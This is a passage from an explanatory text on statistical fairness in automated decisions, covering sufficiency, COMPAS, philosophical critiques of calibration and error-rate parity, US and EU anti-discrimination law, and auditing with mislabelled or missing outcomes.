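Benger and Ligett describe two earlier ways to satisfy sufficiency. In one, Canetti and colleagues (2019) allowed the algorithm to abstain from deciding some cases. If the course's model admits everyone who scored 0.8, rejects everyone who scored 0.2 and leaves the middle band undecided, it satisfies sufficiency, because the PPV is 0.80 and the FOR is 0.20 in both groups. But somebody must still decide whether to admit the 400 people in the middle band, and if that person admits them all, the PPVs return to 0.70 and 0.60.

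Baumann and colleagues (2022) showed how to decide every case by adjusting the decisions afterwards. Their analysis assumes that scores vary continuously and cover the whole range. Many real scores do not, including COMPAS, which has ten values, and the course's score, which has three.

### Finding a pair that both groups can reach

Benger and Ligett solve the problem for scores with a limited number of values. Their method needs a score that is calibrated within each group, and uses each person's group as well as their score. It works on a plane whose axes are the positive predictive value and the false omission rate.

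For one group at a fixed selection rate, selecting the top scorers, with a lottery in the last score band if necessary, gives the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible FOR. Replacing part of this rule with a lottery among the whole group moves both values towards the base rate in a straight line, and every pair of values on that line is reachable. The lines for all selection rates together make up the group's reachable region, and the top-scorer rules form its outer boundary.

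The boundary has a simple formula. Let s be the score in the last band from which the course admits anyone. Let c be the sum, over all higher bands, of the band's share of the group times the difference between its score and s. Then:

PPV = s + c/q

FOR = (p − q·PPV) / (1 − q)

When the last band is the middle one, s is 0.5. In G, 40 per cent of applicants are in the band above, so c is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. In H, c is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

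The two groups can have the same PPV and FOR only at a point that lies in both groups' regions. At each PPV, the edge of this overlap is the group boundary with the higher FOR. Benger and Ligett prove that the rule with the lowest loss always lies on this edge, because at a given overall selection rate a higher PPV means a lower loss. Their algorithm traces the edge piece by piece and picks the point with the lowest loss. That point is usually on one group's boundary and inside the other group's region, so no plain threshold can reach it in the second group.

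In the course, the two boundaries cross at a PPV of 0.74 and an FOR of 0.26. The selection rate at that point is 0.50 for G, since 0.5 + 0.12/0.50 = 0.74, and 0.125 for H, since 0.5 + 0.03/0.125 = 0.74. The course there admits 500 people from G, including half of the middle band, and 125 from H, including an eighth of the middle band.

| What must be equal | Admitted, G and H | G: (FPR, TPR) | H: (FPR, TPR) | PPV, G and H | FOR, G and H | Errors |
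|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 0.5 for both) | 600, 300 | (0.36, 0.84) | (0.176, 0.5625) | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.20 | 520 |
| Selection rate | 300, 300 | (0.12, 0.48) | (0.176, 0.5625) | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.37, 0.20 | 580 |
| PPV | 600, 150 | (0.36, 0.84) | (0.066, 0.33) | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.25 | 520 |
| PPV and FOR | 500, 125 | (0.26, 0.74) | (0.048, 0.29) | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.26, 0.26 | 520 |

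Equalising predictive values does not increase the total loss here only because, when the two kinds of error are equally bad, admitting the middle band is as good as rejecting it. If turning away a finisher were twice as bad as wasting a place, a single threshold for both groups would give a total loss of 740, counting a wasted place as 1 and a rejected finisher as 2. The lowest possible loss with equal PPV and FOR would be 800. The rule that achieves it admits 750 people from G and 300 from H, with a PPV of 0.60 and an FOR of 0.20 in both groups. It requires the course to admit 150 people from G's bottom band while rejecting everyone in H's.

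The last row of the table also has the second-widest gap in TPRs between G and H, after the PPV row. Applicants who would finish the course have a 74 per cent chance of a place if they are in G and a 29 per cent chance if they are in H. Even applicants with the same score of 0.5 have different chances, 50 per cent in G and 12.5 per cent in H. The course's staff could rely on admission meaning the same thing in both groups, but an applicant from H would have good reason to complain.

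### Results on real scores

Benger and Ligett tried the method on three sets of data. The first consists of American credit scores for black and white people, with repayment as the positive outcome:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPV, white and black | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.91 |
| FOR, white and black | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.23 |
| Accuracy | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Accuracy falls only slightly, but the burden falls mainly on black people. Their rule is a threshold both before and after the change, and raising their PPV from 0.79 to 0.91 means raising that threshold. A lender that adopted the new rule would turn down more black applicants, including some who would repay.

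On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 66.3 to 65.6 per cent. The method labels every black defendant with a score of 5 or more as likely to reoffend. The rule for white defendants is partly random, and the fixed threshold closest to it is 6. A white defendant would generally need a higher score to get the same label, which would widen the gap in FPRs that ProPublica objected to. The experiment assumes that each COMPAS score means the same thing for both races, which is only roughly true.

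Benger and Ligett also searched for the rule that gives the groups equal PPV and FOR while keeping the difference in their error rates as small as possible. On COMPAS, this rule was 65.3 per cent accurate, and the groups' TPRs and FPRs still differed from the overall rates by about 15 percentage points on average.

The third test is closer to ordinary use, because the researchers had to train and calibrate a model themselves. The model predicts from census data whether a Californian earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the groups are men and women. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average gap in PPV fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in FOR from 3.3 points to 0.4. Accuracy fell from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent.

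The remaining gaps come from imperfect calibration. Benger and Ligett prove that the gap in each predictive value is at most twice the largest calibration error in any band. In practice the gaps were usually much smaller than this limit, and they typically stayed below one percentage point even with only a tenth of the calibration data.

Adding more groups makes exact equality harder, because all their regions must overlap at once. A trivial solution always exists. If the course admitted everyone from G and nobody from H, everyone admitted would come from G and everyone rejected from H. No predictive value could then differ between the groups, so the rule would meet the formal definition of sufficiency. Benger and Ligett's main method excludes such rules by requiring both decisions to occur in every group. Anyone who writes sufficiency into a contract or policy should add the same condition.

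## Deciding which inequality to accept

Every threshold rule applied to G and H so far leaves the two groups unequal in some way. We can calculate these inequalities and what we would have to give up to remove them, but we can't calculate which matter most. A lender, a court and a benefits office can reasonably rank them differently, because the same kind of error has different consequences for people in each setting.

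### Questions about the decision

As explained in the first section, the TPR matters most when a positive decision benefits the person, and the FPR matters most when it burdens them.

Who is harmed by each kind of error also matters. In diabetes screening, both kinds harm the patient, who either takes a needless blood test or misses early treatment. In pre-trial detention, a false positive harms the defendant and often the defendant's family, while a false negative may harm a stranger, so setting the threshold means trading one person's interests against another's.

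A rule that takes places from one group is easier to defend when places are limited, because other people get those places, as the discussion of levelling down showed. Fraud inspections are similar, because inspectors who spend less time on one group have more time for the rest.

Past injustice can affect the recorded outcome in two ways. It can make the record inaccurate, for instance if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. It can also cause a real difference in outcomes between groups, for instance if worse schools led to lower incomes and more defaults. Better data would correct only the first problem.

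| | Lending | Pre-trial detention | Fraud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive decision | a loan, usually a benefit | jail, a burden | an investigation, a burden |
| Main grievance | good borrower refused | harmless defendant jailed | honest claimant investigated |
| Others who bear errors | lender | crime victims, families | taxpayers |
| Fixed number? | usually not | usually not | yes, set by staff time |
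| Likely injustice in the outcome | unequal income and wealth | unequal policing | unequal checking in the past |
| Rates to compare first | TPR | FPR, and rearrest at the same score | selection rate and FPR, using random checks |

The last row is only a starting point. A lender that lowers the threshold for one group to equalise TPRs will also make more loans that fail. Defaults hurt borrowers as well as the bank, so the lender should monitor the PPV in that group. A court that closed a gap in FPRs by jailing more harmless white defendants would harm them without helping black defendants. Raising the threshold for everyone lowers the FPR in both groups, as happened when ProPublica counted only COMPAS scores of 8 or more as high risk.

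An institution can also change what the decision does to people. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that criminal justice officials should respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever they can. She adds that a risk nobody can measure without racial distortion cannot justify coercion. A fraud agency can tolerate a higher FPR if a flag leads only to a register check that the person doesn't notice.

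### The case for calibration alone

Philosophers have asked whether fairness requires any of these statistical measures. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, addresses this with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

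Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If heads come up exactly as often as the labels imply, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| FNR | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
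| FOR | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact and makes the best possible predictions. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, and that none of the measures it violates can be necessary for fairness. Of the eleven he considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups, because a coin with a given label has the same chance of heads in both rooms.

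Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether predictions are fair to individuals in virtue of their group membership, not whether the decisions people base on those predictions are fair. He accepts that an unequal error rate may be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. He also lists different thresholds for different groups as one possible response to an unjust result. A court could therefore accept his argument and still decide that it should not jail people at the rates its algorithm implies.

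One reply to the coin example appears in *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), which summarises a paper arguing that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin, a credit score describes what happened to other people with similar records. An applicant may object to being judged by those people's outcomes.

Hedden partly answers this with a second version of the example, in which he assigns real people to rooms at random, whatever unfair histories produced their records. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, even though being in a particular room has had no effect on anyone. This counts against the claim that unequal error rates are unfair by definition. But the example has little bearing on race, because nobody assigns race at random and it affects the schools, jobs and police attention that produce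 a person's record. Hedden stresses this limit.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that even calibration is required. He argues that people don't consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### What a score means for one person

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects that each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups and not for others.

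COMPAS is a real example. About 60 per cent of both black and white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended (see the section on one threshold). *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rate at that score was about 55 per cent for women and 65 per cent for men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who knows only that the scores are calibrated by race therefore can't tell how likely a particular black woman with a 7 is to reoffend.

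This is a version of the reference class problem, an old puzzle in probability theory about which of a person's many groups should determine their probability. Calibrating the score for every possible group would solve it, but only a perfect predictor can do that, because for any other predictor someone could define a group containing just the people it gets wrong. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up the probability directly and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration offers.

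Hu also considers the reply that only certain socially important groups count. The philosopher Benjamin Eva imagines an insurer that gives some drivers a risk score of 5 per cent. The true risk is 3.75 per cent for the young drivers with that score and 2.5 per cent for the old ones, so the score overstates the old drivers' risk by more. At another score, old drivers benefit from the error, and Eva concludes that the insurer is not unfair to them as a group. Hu objects that this does not help an old driver with a good credit record, who pays too much however the insurer treats old drivers with bad records.

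Error rates have the same weakness. In *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, Cangiotti and Loi (2022) define a procedure as fair to groups if people who deserve the same outcome have the same chance of it, whatever their other features. They prove that no imperfect procedure can guarantee this for every possible group unless it uses chance or gives everyone the same decision. A fixed rule always gives the same decision for the same facts, so among equally deserving people, those with some sets of facts always get the right result and those with others always get the wrong one. In the course, the 140 people in H's bottom band who would have finished have a TPR of 0, while people with higher scores who would finish have a TPR of 1.

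So neither side can offer equality across all groups, and an institution has to choose the groups on moral and legal grounds before it measures anything. That weakens the claim that calibration protects each individual, but a calibration check would still reveal a score that overstates the risk of a whole racial group and so misleads everyone who relies on it. A compromise may also be possible. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker relative of calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equalised odds in some non-trivial cases.

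### Is an unequal false positive rate a grievance?

Long argues that people in the group with the higher FPR have no valid complaint about that difference. He imagines a course with two discussion sections whose papers deserve either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In each section, 80 per cent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

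| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| FPR (undeserved Bs among A papers) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to be misgraded this way as an equally good student in Section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no complaint about his group's treatment, because being in Section 1 would not have helped him. Any B there would also have had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Long adds a variant in which the teacher grades Section 1 slightly more harshly and gives 12 Bs, of which 3 are wrong. Section 1 still has the lower FPR, at 15 per cent, but Filbert should now prefer to stay in Section 2, because a B in Section 1 has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong.

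The numbers in the example cause a difficulty that Long does not discuss. Of the 20 As in Section 1, 2 should have been Bs, compared with 4 of the 10 As in Section 2. The grades therefore satisfy predictive parity for Bs but fail the equivalent for As, so the equal 20 per cent cannot by itself show that the teacher treated the sections alike. If she judged the contents of every paper by the same standard, she did treat them alike, moving Filbert's paper to the other section would change nothing, and Long is right. If she read Section 2 more carelessly, Filbert has a complaint, and the FPR would have been some evidence for it.

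Long thinks people who defend equal FPRs as a kind of equal opportunity are imagining a decision-maker who already knows who qualifies. Suppose organisers know that 150 people qualify for a trip with only 120 places. A lottery giving each person a 20 per cent chance of exclusion is fair, and it equalises the exclusion rate among qualified men and women. But a court does not know which defendants are harmless, so it can equalise their chances only by using different thresholds for people who look equally risky.

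In Long's variant where high-risk defendants receive cash, equalising the FPR would mean setting a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. This seems a decisive objection to equalising the FPR in every case, but Long names situations in which the FPR does matter. Jailing many harmless people from one neighbourhood may do damage that grows with their number, and employers may draw harmful conclusions about everyone in a group that the police often flag. Both effects make false positives in the affected group more harmful, which he thinks can justify a higher threshold for its members. He also suspects that the fairest policy is to abolish most pre-trial detention.

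### Error rates as a warning

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) begins by distinguishing what to believe from what to do. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit him of a crime but find him liable if Bill sues for damages. The juror is equally sure in both trials, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. Predictive parity concerns how much a decision-maker should believe a score. Hellman argues that fairness is mostly about how people are treated, so it has more to do with the balance between false positives and false negatives.

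She proposes comparing the ratio of the FPR to the FNR. By ProPublica's figures, this ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. It looks as if the court worried mainly about releasing dangerous people when the defendants were black, and about jailing harmless people when they were white.

An exam example shows the same problem without the history of race. Grades are about equally reliable for both sexes, since 75 per cent of women's As and 76 per cent of men's As go to students who know the material. But 58 per cent of well-prepared men get a C, compared with 9 per cent of well-prepared women. Predictive values alone don't show this difference.

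Hellman treats such a gap between groups' error ratios as a reason to check the data more carefully than usual and to hesitate before using it even if it is accurate, especially when one group has suffered discrimination. She does not say that the gap proves unfairness. A ratio of errors expresses a standard of proof only among people against whom the evidence is equally strong, and groups differ in how many people have strong evidence against them. G and H, for example, have ratios of 2.25 and 0.40 under a single threshold and equal costs. In Hedden's rooms the ratios are 3 and 1.

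The second reason rests on what she calls compounding injustice. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison longer for that reason makes no factual mistake, but it adds to a wrong that someone else did to them. Unequal base rates between races may also result from past injustice.

This argument explains something that calibration leaves out, but the ratio is an awkward tool for it. A gap in base rates already gives the same warning, and the ratio changes with the threshold even when the groups' histories stay the same. The ratio does show the consequences for people, but an institution can show them more simply by publishing the FPR and the FNR separately, with the number of people affected.

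Another legal scholar, Aziz Huq, would count benefits to the whole minority group, including people who avoid becoming victims because the court jailed someone dangerous. Hellman rejects this approach. In the exam, the well-prepared men with Cs become weaker competitors for jobs, which helps unprepared men who never took it but doesn't make the exam fair to the men who did. Her reply seems right about fairness among the people scored. But a court also has to consider victims when it decides whether to detain anyone, so Huq's question still needs a separate answer.

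### Thresholds from costs and benefits

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues propose setting thresholds by their consequences instead of aiming for equal rates. Their example is diabetes, which affects 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of white Americans in their survey data. If early treatment is worth 50 times the expense and inconvenience of a test, doctors should test everyone whose risk is at least 2 per cent.

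The researchers use a published recommended threshold of 1.5 per cent, at which 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of white Americans are tested. The false positive rates are 79 and 67 per cent, respectively. Raising the threshold to 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1 per cent for white Americans would mean testing 75 per cent of each group.

A threshold of 1.5 per cent implies that treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. Under the equalised rule, an Asian American with a 2 per cent risk would go without a test worth a third more than it costs, and a white American with a 1.2 per cent risk would get a test worth a fifth less than it costs. Both are worse off, and nobody else gains. This is the clearest case against equalising selection rates or FPRs, because each patient bears the harm of either error and tests are not scarce.

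College admissions are harder, because places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. The paper claims that imposing several popular fairness definitions usually produces a class that is both less diverse and less prepared than the college could have admitted by pursuing those two aims directly. That is a good reason to state the aims openly, but it helps less if the college's staff cannot agree on them or its lawyers say it may not pursue diversity by race.

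Much then depends on whose losses are counted. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, since they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He proposes studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups.

The hypothetical lender in the credit-score study breaks even when 82 per cent of borrowers repay, because a bad loan loses 4.6 times what a good one earns. Suppose a good loan is worth twice as much to the borrower as to the lender, and a default costs the borrower as much as the lender earns on a good loan. Counting borrowers' gains and losses as well as the lender's would lower the threshold from 82 to 65 per cent. The same threshold would still apply to everyone, but many more people would get loans.

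Long raises a different doubt, that jailing someone who would have done no harm may violate that person's rights, and it is unclear how to count a rights violation as a cost. So for detention, calculating costs can show that a threshold is too low but probably cannot justify one by itself. For screening, lending and course places, setting thresholds by the costs to everyone seems the best default. Each group's error rates are still useful for finding costs that the calculation left out.

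### American employment law

The law may forbid the method an institution needs to equalise its chosen measure. US law separates disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, an unjustified difference in results. An earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees and had little to do with doing the job well. The Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful whatever the company's motive. The same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

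In 1991 Congress amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, to bar employers from altering scores or using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies whichever rate the employer hopes to equalise between groups.

The four-fifths rule concerns selection rates. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the course were an employer and G and H were racial groups, its options would look like this:

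| Rule | H's selection rate divided by G's | Above four-fifths? | Different standards by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.5 | 0.50 | no | no |
| One threshold, 0.8 | 0.25 | no | no |
| Equal FPR | 0.72 | no | yes |
| Equal TPR | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| Equalised odds | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| Equal selection rates | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| Equal PPV | 0.25 | no | yes |

Every rule that meets the four-fifths standard violates the 1991 ban. The employer's lawful options are to show that the hiring test is necessary for the job, replace it with one that predicts performance as well and excludes fewer members of H, or lower the threshold for everyone.

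Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule, which software companies often treat as a legal standard, is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They add that it flags some harmless practices and misses others that deserve scrutiny. If an employer hires 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold, but chance could easily explain the difference. If it hires 50 per cent of 50,000 men and 42 per cent of 50,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the threshold, but chance cannot explain the difference.

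New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, also relies on selection rates. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate each group's selection rate and divide it by the highest group rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. Employers must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require error rates, so an audit would not reveal that a tool selected one group's members at random.

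### Courts, credit and the federal retreat

Public bodies also have to satisfy the Constitution, under which explicit racial classifications are presumptively suspect. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel described some race-conscious college admissions as lawful, but in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering an applicant's race.

Hellman thinks that using a different cut-off for black defendants would be disparate treatment, but that using race to decide which other facts are predictive need not be. If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants only, an algorithm could take it into account for them alone. This would make scores more accurate and could narrow the gaps in error rates between the groups. Her argument is about constitutional law, and it would be risky for an employer to rely on it given the wording of the 1991 ban.

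Leaving a protected trait out of a model can have serious consequences. In the diabetes data, a model without race underestimates Asian patients' risk. Under that model, a nominal threshold of 1.5 per cent works like a threshold of 3 per cent for Asian patients and 1 per cent for white patients.

Few lawmakers have tried to require equal error rates. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required them for pre-trial risk tools, but it did not pass with that requirement. If it had, courts could usually have complied only by using a different threshold for each race, which the Constitution makes very hard to defend.

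Federal agencies are doing less to police unequal results. An executive order of April 2025 made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations it funds. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected job applicants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, and state laws continue to apply.

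In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids treating applicants differently by race or sex, which rules out using the credit-score study's group thresholds for an ordinary loan. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from the rules under that act and to restrict special-purpose credit programmes, which had allowed lenders to set separate terms for disadvantaged groups. Lenders need to check the current rule before relying on either. Outside mortgages, they generally may not ask about an applicant's race, so many cannot calculate each group's TPR directly.

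### European rules on sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and religion, though not sex or age. This creates a problem for auditors, who cannot compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing or estimating each person's ethnicity.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception that allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period.

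The act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't specify which rate to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. A provider could therefore use the exception to calculate any of the measures in the earlier sections. It probably could not use the exception to apply a separate threshold to each ethnic group, because it would need to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system operates. Retraining the model or changing its inputs fits the exception better.

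In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Anyone who wants to rely on the wider permission should check the text in force.

| Rule | What it measures | Effect on equalising other rates |
|---|---|---|
| US ban of 1991 on adjusting employment tests | no rate, only whether scores or cut-offs depend on group | forbids group thresholds, whichever rate they equalise |
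| Four-fifths rule | selection rates | forbids no method, but equal PPVs may fail it badly |
| New York City hiring audits | selection rates, or shares above the median score | none, since employers only have to publish |
| US credit law | different treatment, with disparate impact in dispute | forbids group thresholds for ordinary loans |
| EU AI Act, Article 10(5) | no named rate | allows sensitive data for testing and correction, probably not for group thresholds in use |
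| Dutch framework for risk profiles | chance of a check compared with random sampling | forbids race as a criterion, and so thresholds by ethnic group |

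## Checking whether the measured rates can be trusted

The calculations so far assume that the counts of true and false positives are correct. In the course example, those counts were given, but real records contain wrong outcomes, leave others out, cover too few people or describe a population that has since changed. Any of these faults can create a gap between groups, hide one or reverse its direction.

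### Wrong labels

The recorded outcome is often a stand-in for the true one. Courts record arrests instead of crimes, and benefits agencies record what an investigator concluded. If the stand-in misses more true cases in one group than in another, most of the measured rates shift even though the decisions are the same.

Suppose an auditor has a record of how all 1,000 applicants from H would have done, but it wrongly lists 80 of the 320 finishers as non-finishers. The effect depends on who the 80 are:

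| Rate for H | Correct record | 80 missing at random | 80 missing, all rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Selection rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| TPR | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| FPR | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.158 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| FOR | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.086 |

If the record misses finishers at random, 45 of the 180 true positives turn into false positives. The base rate and the PPV both fall by a quarter, and the TPR stays the same. With m as the share of true outcomes missing, the FPR becomes an average of the true FPR and the TPR:

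recorded FPR = [(1 − p)·FPR + m·p·TPR] / [(1 − p) + m·p]

If G's record is complete, an auditor would measure a PPV gap of 25 points between the groups when the true gap is 10, and an FPR gap of 14 points when the true gap is 18.

The last column shows what happens when an institution tracks the people it selects more closely than everyone else. All the missing outcomes then belong to people it did not select, and the classifier appears to identify 75 per cent of the finishers when it actually identifies 56 per cent.

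The measured rates may be unreliable if the recorded base rate rises and falls with the amount of checking, or if two reviewers disagree about the same file. The remedy is to have reviewers judge a sample from each group again without seeing the score or the person's group, or to use a second source that depends less on discretion.

Wrong labels also damage the model. In experiments described in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), switching some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative changed the group's TPR much more than having too few of its members in the data did. Even weak label noise made it better to leave the group out of training altogether.

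### A hiring model that looked fair

Auditors rarely know what the correct labels would have been, but experiments with invented applicants can come close to providing them. Economists sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 American job openings, varying the age of otherwise comparable applicants, so the callback rates for younger and older applicants should have been equal. Employers called back 19 per cent of the younger applicants and 14 per cent of the older ones.

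Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, trained models on these data to predict callbacks and gave the top 16 per cent of applicants a positive decision. They then tried a common correction, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Judged by the employers' actual callbacks, this seemed to have overcorrected slightly. One corrected model, a random forest, had an FPR about 3 percentage points lower for younger applicants than for older ones.

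The researchers next repaired the labels used for testing. They estimated how much age had changed each applicant's chance of a callback, then reversed the most affected labels until the callback rates were equal. When tested against the repaired labels, the same random forest had an FPR 4.2 points *higher* for younger applicants. The gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, which the researchers emphasise as a disparity of about 10 per cent. Repairing the training labels as well cut the random forest's gap to 1.7 points.

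The direction of this change is more certain than its size. The repair takes callbacks from younger applicants and gives them to older ones, which almost guarantees that the measured gap will move in this direction. The experiment guarantees that the overall callback rates should match, but a model chose which individual labels to reverse. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of the applicants' true quality.

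### Missing labels

A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes some audits meaningless. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a TPR gap calculated only from accepted people is always zero. In the course's real records, only people who got a place have a known outcome, so the TPR would be 100 per cent in both groups. A TPR at or near 100 per cent in every group therefore suggests that the auditor has left out the people who were rejected.

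Many institutions fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, which can also hide a gap. Suppose the course's model is right about G's rejected applicants but predicts that 10 per cent of H's would finish, when the true figure is 20 per cent. H then appears to have 250 finishers instead of 320, and its TPR appears to be 180/250, or 0.72, instead of 0.5625. The measured gap with G shrinks from 28 percentage points to 12. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion grows with both the group's rejection rate and the error in the predictions, so an institution knows least about the rates of the groups it rejects most.

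The simplest remedy is a random sample, as in the fraud audits discussed earlier. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to check its model for Universal Credit advances. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group. If that means a flagged request is three times as likely to be fraudulent as a request picked at random, the TPR is three times the selection rate. A model that flagged 5 per cent of requests would then catch 15 per cent of the fraudulent ones. To compare groups of claimants, DWP would need a large enough random sample from each.

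Random audits can reveal what a tax agency's ordinary audits miss. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it selects returns without knowing anyone's race. Its ordinary audits could not show whether unpaid tax explained the gap, because they cover only the returns it chose. The researchers therefore used a separate research programme that audits randomly chosen returns line by line. Brown reports for the NNPA Newswire that when they simulated selecting the taxpayers who had under-reported the most, the difference reversed, and the IRS would have audited more non-Black taxpayers than Black ones.

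### Using differences between judges

A court cannot easily release a random sample of dangerous defendants to see what they do. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. In New York City, defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix. Some judges release 85 per cent or more of their defendants.

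A judge who released everyone would reveal the true base rate of misconduct, which here means missing a court date or being rearrested. No such judge exists, so the method estimates what one would have seen. With invented figures for one racial group, it works like this:

1. For each judge, calculate the share of defendants released and the misconduct rate among those released. Suppose judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants see misconduct rates of 24, 26 and 28 per cent.
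2. Draw a line through these points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. It reaches 30 per cent, which is the estimated base rate.
3. Do the same for the share of released defendants whom the algorithm flagged and who then committed misconduct. If that line reaches 18 per cent, the TPR is 0.18/0.30, or 0.60.
4. The algorithm can score everybody, so its selection rate is known. If it flags 32 per cent of all defendants, the FPR is (0.32 − 0.18)/0.70, or 0.20.

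Arnold and colleagues applied the approach to New York arraignments from 2008 to 2013. They first trained a conventional risk score only on released defendants. Its scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same true outcome, partly because the Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction.

To remove the gap, the researchers took each input, such as earlier convictions, and subtracted the racial difference that remained among people with the same outcome. The resulting score had no gap and a mean squared error 12.1 per cent lower than the conventional score's, a result they call a rare "free lunch". All of the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which by itself cut the error by about 12.5 per cent and left the racial gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap then reduced accuracy slightly.

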